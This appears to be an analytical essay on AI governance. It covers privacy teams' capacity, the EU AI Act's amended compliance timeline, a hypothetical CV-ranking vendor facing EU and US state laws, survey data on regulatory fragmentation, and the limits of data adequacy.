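People who work on both privacy and AI governance have median pay 38% higher than those who work only on privacy. This gap may not be a good reason for a privacy officer to learn about AI, because seniority could explain much of it. Chief privacy officers are more likely than other privacy staff to have AI duties, and they would earn more anyway. The medians also mix countries with very different pay.

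On balance, technical skill appears somewhat scarcer, which counts against leadership by a team made up mainly of lawyers. But many privacy teams aren't mostly lawyers. The average team in the IAPP's 2024 report has about 14 people, including six cybersecurity professionals and only two privacy lawyers. Such a team could lead AI governance with some help from data scientists. A small company whose privacy team is one lawyer would have to find most of the technical skill elsewhere.

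### Whether staff come with the added duties

Jones's argument depends on privacy teams having people who can take on the work. In the IAPP's 2024 survey, teams had grown by 5.7% over the previous year, down from 11.7% in 2022. Only a third of respondents said their team had grown, while 80% had taken on duties outside privacy. At least 47% therefore had extra duties and a team that hadn't grown in the past year. Some may have hired earlier, since the 80% figure isn't limited to duties added in the past year, but 62% of all respondents said their organisation had no recruitment plans.

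ISACA's newer figures are worse. The median privacy team in its 2026 survey had five people, down from eight a year before. A cut of more than a third in one year would be drastic, so part of the fall may come from a different mix of respondents. Some decline is believable, though, because half of the respondents expected their privacy budget to shrink over the next year and only 22% expected it to grow. The IAPP's figures cover the year to spring 2024, so they don't contradict this.

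AI tools could make up for some of the missing staff. In 2024, 56% of the IAPP's respondents said their organisation carried out privacy impact assessments manually, and only 4% had fully automated them. The board member reports that privacy and AI governance teams at the association's 2026 summit were discussing agents they had built to help with these assessments. But only 13% of ISACA's respondents used AI in their privacy work, and another 38% planned to within a year. For now, most teams would have to fit AI governance around their existing work. The IAPP's 2024 report warns that new duties without enough skills or resources could lead to burnout and missed targets.

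## Complying with the EU AI Act and with rules that differ between countries

Jones has said little in public about how a company should comply with the EU AI Act. In Anti-Corruption Report's *Answers to Top Questions About the E.U. AI Act*, written soon after the EU approved the law, he said that companies were shifting to "make sense of it and make a success of it". He was describing their mood and gave no figures. He also hosted two online discussions in the spring of 2024. His guest in *The EU AI Act's future regulatory landscape and organizational compliance efforts* (2024) was the Romanian MEP Dragoş Tudorache. In IAPP's *EU AI Act compliance priorities* (2024), his guests were Casovan and Alexandra Ebert of MOSTLY AI, and the topics included which organisations the Act covers and what they should do first.

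Jones told AdExchanger in 2023 that he was "very cynical" of any organisation that claims to comply fully with any law. He said it is getting harder to state exactly what a business does, let alone match that to a regulation. He gave the example of a person who withdraws consent after a company has fed their data into an algorithm, and asked whether a machine can really unlearn it. He was talking about privacy law, but the AI Act raises a similar problem, since a company has to know what AI it uses, and for what, before it can tell which rules apply. His cynicism is also a reason to be careful with the IAPP's later figures on confidence in complying with the Act.

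### The advice Jones signed in 2024

*AI Governance in Practice Report 2024* (Casovan, Jones and Chaudhry, 2024), written for the IAPP and the consultancy FTI Consulting, offers more practical help. In the executive summary, Casovan, Jones, Chaudhry and three FTI staff write that AI governance should be a priority now.

They suggest that companies adapt the risk procedures they already have. Their outline of an AI system's life cycle includes legal checks when the company plans the system, after it gathers the data but before it chooses an algorithm, and after a pilot. The second check can save a lot of money, because a company that discovers after training that it had no right to use some of the data may have to retrain the system.

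Knowing which rules to check is harder. The report lists 29 "prominent and consequential" efforts, from the GDPR to voluntary commitments and technical standards. Many aren't laws, and the list soon went out of date. President Trump revoked one entry, President Biden's executive order on AI, in January 2025.

Starting "now" was good advice for the practices that the Act bans, because those bans took effect in February 2025. It is less clearly right for high-risk systems. A company that started early has had more time to find out what AI it uses, but it prepared its documents before the EU had finished the standards and guidance, so it may have to redo some of them.

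### What applies now and what the EU postponed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and, for older general-purpose models, from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, and a duty to train staff in using AI |
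| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, and enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by certain systems on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
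| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that the EU already regulates |

The rules for high-risk uses, originally due in August 2026, were postponed by 16 months, and those for regulated products by a year. The Commission had proposed the change partly to reduce paperwork, but the Future of Privacy Forum also points to delays in the European standards that companies need in order to comply. The schedule could still be tight, because the Commission has until August 2027 to publish its final guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, only four months before the hiring rules apply. Companies have had a draft of the guidelines since May 2026.

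The Omnibus also weakened the training duty. Companies once had to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among staff, and now they have to support its development.

Which authority enforces the AI Act depends on the system. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It also supervises AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers those that EU institutions use. A company that breaks the transparency rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to the Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026).

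When the Future of Privacy Forum wrote about the Omnibus in summer 2026, several EU countries had still not appointed national authorities, a year after the deadline. Only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had given the Commission a final contact point, and three more had given a provisional one.

Jones gives no view on the rules for the most capable models in his interviews, reports or listed talks. His colleague Zweifel-Keegan covers that subject for the IAPP.

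### A recruitment tool sold in the EU and the US

Suppose a company in Dublin, with 500 employees and a turnover of €100 million, sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. Its customers are employers in Germany, Illinois and Colorado.

The tool is high-risk in the EU because the European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example. From December 2027 the company will need a risk management system, a quality management system, technical documentation, and a plan for monitoring the tool after sale. The Omnibus lets the company use a simplified template for the documentation because it has fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of no more than €150 million. The German employers will have their own duties.

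Some rules apply already. If the tool has a chatbot that asks applicants questions, the chatbot must tell them it is an AI. If the tool analyses video interviews to infer whether an applicant is nervous, it is probably illegal, because the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces.

The company also needs data on applicants' ethnicity to test the tool for bias. The Omnibus allows companies to use such sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, in other systems. But the GDPR still applies alongside the Act. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported in June that companies were waiting for joint guidelines from the Commission and the European Data Protection Board on how the two laws fit together, and that the final version could come by the end of the year.

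A national authority would supervise this tool if the company built it on another developer's model, but the AI Office would supervise the same tool if a large AI developer built it on its own model and sold it. Two competing products could therefore have different supervisors under the same law.

In the US, the company has to check the laws of each state. Loring (2025), in *The Fragmentation Problem*, invites readers to map their duties state by state, and lists laws on AI in employment in Illinois, algorithmic discrimination in Colorado, disclosure in Utah and catastrophic risks in California. The list makes the burden look heavier than it is for most companies. California's law, for example, applies to developers of the most advanced models, so a company that ranks CVs can ignore it. The list dates from November 2025, so the company would have to check whether each state has changed its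 law since.

It also can't assume that the state laws will disappear. PYMNTS reports that an executive order directed the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws, including those of Colorado and California. The company still has to obey Colorado's law despite a challenge, unless a court blocks the law or the legislature changes it.

Much of the work done for one jurisdiction still applies in others. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2025), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, compared more than 40 regulatory documents from the EU, the US and Asia and found overlapping controls. The Dublin company can test once for discrimination and use the results for its German, Illinois and Colorado customers. It then has to find out what counts as discrimination under each law, whom it must inform and in what form it must keep the evidence. For a small company, that legal work could cost more than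 the test.

### How worried organisations are about conflicting rules

Regulatory fragmentation means that countries' rules differ or conflict, so one way of complying does not work everywhere. In the *Digital Risk Report 2026*, LaLonde and Jones write that many multinational organisations feel "stuck in a jurisdictional quagmire" because complying in one market may mean breaking the law in another.

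LaLonde and Jones take their main figures from the *Navigate* index, for which nearly 600 people each chose three risks from a list. They say the list had 23 risks, one more than in the index itself, but this makes little difference to the arithmetic. They report that 81% of respondents chose at least one geopolitical risk, which they take as a sign of anxiety about the stability of international business.

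But people choosing at random would often pick a geopolitical risk too. The list had at least five, since five of the ten most popular risks were geopolitical. If exactly five of the 23 risks were geopolitical, someone picking three at random would have a 54% chance of picking at least one (1 − 18/23 × 17/22 × 16/21). If seven were, the chance would be 68%. The actual figure of four in five is probably above chance, but it is much less striking than it sounds.

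LaLonde and Jones also report that 77% chose at least one organisational risk, such as a small budget or outdated processes. In a sample of this size, a gap of four points doesn't show that respondents worry more about geopolitics than about their own organisations.

The figure for conflicting rules is more useful because it concerns a single risk. Overall, 22% of respondents chose that risk, compared with about 13% if they had spread their choices evenly. The share was 35% in organisations with revenue below $10 million and 40% in those with fewer than 50 employees. These two groups must overlap a lot, so the two figures amount to one finding. LaLonde and Jones don't give the size of either group. If 50 respondents worked in the smallest organisations, the 40% would have a margin of error of about 14 points, and the difference from the overall figure would probably be real. If only 20 did,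 the margin would be 21 points, and the difference might not be real.

A company of 30 people can't employ a lawyer for each country, which is a good reason to expect such a difference. But some of the small organisations in an IAPP survey are probably consultancies and law firms, whose staff may have been thinking of their clients' problems.

The option that respondents chose may also have been worded more mildly than "conflicting". In the IAPP's 2025 index it read "increasingly multipolar, siloed or fragmented governance norms and rules", which covers rules that differ without conflicting. That year 31% chose it, but this doesn't mean that the worry has since faded. Respondents in 2025 chose between seven and eight risks each on average (the published percentages add up to about 760%), so any one risk was likely to get a higher share.

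In a separate question about privacy and data protection, nearly 40% of respondents named inconsistent national requirements "that create conflicting obligations" as the main policy and legal obstacle to more predictable rules. Most countries have had privacy and data protection laws for longer than they have had laws on AI.

### One approach everywhere or a separate one for each market

In the IAPP's 2025 digital governance survey, Jones and colleagues found that 60% of organisations take a global approach with local variations, 20% take one approach everywhere and 20% take a separate approach to each market. The Dublin company would be taking the most common approach if it tested every version of its tool for discrimination but prepared the EU's technical documentation only for the version it sells in Europe.

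A company that takes one approach everywhere usually has to follow the strictest rule. This is simple to explain to staff, and it gives customers in countries with weaker laws more protection than those laws require. LaLonde and Jones warn that it may be "prohibitively costly" and may leave a company behind competitors in places with looser rules. Several of the senior leaders they interviewed raised the same problem, but LaLonde and Jones do not estimate the cost.

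The cost of following EU rules everywhere probably depends on the kind of rule. Once the Dublin company has written its technical documentation for Germany, it can give the same documents to a customer in Illinois for almost nothing. But if the company removes its video analysis everywhere because the EU bans it, it may lose American sales every year to a rival that still offers the feature.

Sometimes no single jurisdiction has the strictest rules. According to an article in ProMarket, China requires providers of recommendation algorithms to prevent price discrimination, while the EU bans social scoring and imposes duties concerning biased training data in high-risk systems. A company that wanted one approach for both would have to combine the two sets of rules.

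Jones and colleagues reported that 87% of organisations in the 2025 survey would continue to invest in digital governance even if governments deregulated. The respondents work in governance, and many of them don't set its budget. A year later, LaLonde and Jones wrote that organisations were giving governance and compliance a lower priority, which suggests that the 87% figure was too high.

Software can do some of the compliance work. In *RegTech Report 2026*, Jones and Saz Kanthasamy draw on a survey of more than 600 people in 50 countries and territories, conducted between February and April 2026. They write that compliance software has become widespread, partly because regulators increasingly expect organisations to use data and audit trails to prove that they comply. The Dublin company could use software to store each test result once and link it to every law that requires it.

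Jones and Kanthasamy also find that many organisations have accumulated tools that don't always work together, and that a growing number are thinking of changing supplier. If one program lists the company's personal data and another lists its AI systems, someone still has to notice when the lists conflict. Software also can't decide whether a test that meets Colorado's requirements is good enough to meet Germany's.

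### What data adequacy can and can't offer AI rules

Jones worked for years on one way to reduce this kind of burden, interoperability, which means arrangements that let different national rules work together without being identical. Data adequacy is an example. American and European privacy laws differ a lot, but *United States and the European Union Begin Implementation* explains that the EU accepts that an American company protects personal data well enough if it commits to a set of privacy principles and certifies this every year to the US Department of Commerce. IAPP's *New developments in global adequacy capabilities* adds that adequacy decisions could become easier as more countries bring their privacy laws into line with international standards.

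The idea of judging a law by its outcome could also apply to AI. A regulator might accept a discrimination test that a company ran for another country, if the test measured what the regulator needs to know. Shared technical standards help make this possible. Fortune (2025) reports that international companies use one of them, ISO 42001, as a guide to complying with European rules.

The legal mechanism doesn't carry over to the AI Act, because adequacy concerns data that leaves the EU, whereas the Act covers systems that companies sell or use inside it, wherever they were made. Even if the Commission thought Colorado's law was as good as the Act, a company in Denver would still have to follow the Act to sell its tool in Germany. The nearest equivalent in the Act allows foreign testing bodies to certify products if their country has an agreement with the EU. That wouldn't help much with recruitment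 tools, because their providers generally assess their own compliance.

An adequacy decision also concerns only personal data. AI laws cover hiring, medical devices, deepfakes and much else, and a country could be strict about one and careless about another. The method is slow even for personal data. The Atlantic Council's *More than Adequate* (2023) argues that the EU's capacity to assess other countries "cannot scale globally", and that governments don't always agree on which countries are adequate.

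Jones may have views on how far the comparison goes, but he doesn't reveal them in his talks. He discussed data transfers with a Commission official in *EU data transfers* (Jones and Gencarelli, 2023). The IAPP lists him as moderator of a 2024 session called "Nations United? Global AI Governance Initiatives" and as a speaker in 2025 on the "benefits, limits and uncertainties" of regulatory cooperation. He also took part in a British parliamentary group's meeting in March 2025, which considered what could help organisations "cohere and coordinate" across digital laws (APPG AI, *From Digital Entropy to Digital Responsibility*, 2025).

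### The case for leaving the rules different

Some politicians want AI rules to differ between jurisdictions. Fortune reports that Florida Governor Ron DeSantis wrote that an executive order can't override state legislation, and that Utah Governor Spencer Cox was "very worried" about federal interference with states' ability to regulate AI. Their objection is about who should decide, so making compliance cheaper wouldn't resolve it. National governments can make the same argument. The IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* (2025) covers 11 jurisdictions and describes many as "staking their own path". Jones helped to write its article on the UK (Milner-Smith, Ramsay and colleagues, 2025).

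Different rules also let states experiment. Nobody yet knows which kind of law best prevents unfair hiring by AI, and if Illinois and Colorado try different ones, other states can copy whichever works better. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on somebody measuring the results and on the laws staying in place long enough to produce them. Meanwhile, small companies that sell in both states pay a large part of the cost.

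Others expect the differences to shrink because EU rules spread abroad. In their infographic *EU AI Act*, Jones and Pliauškaitė call the law a "keystone regulation" for AI in the EU "and around the world". The best evidence of this spread is in Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026), which reports research showing that nearly half of the companies that cite the Act in their governance disclosures have no legal duty to follow it. However, the companies that cite the Act may be a small part of all companies, and they can cite it without complying with it.

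The EU can also change a rule after other countries have copied it. In *Privacy, AI and the need for a coherent global baseline* (McGruer), a policy director at the technology trade body ITI asks what will happen to countries that modelled their privacy laws on the GDPR if the EU adopts the changes the Commission proposed in November 2025. Companies in those countries could have to follow the old version at home and the new one in Europe.
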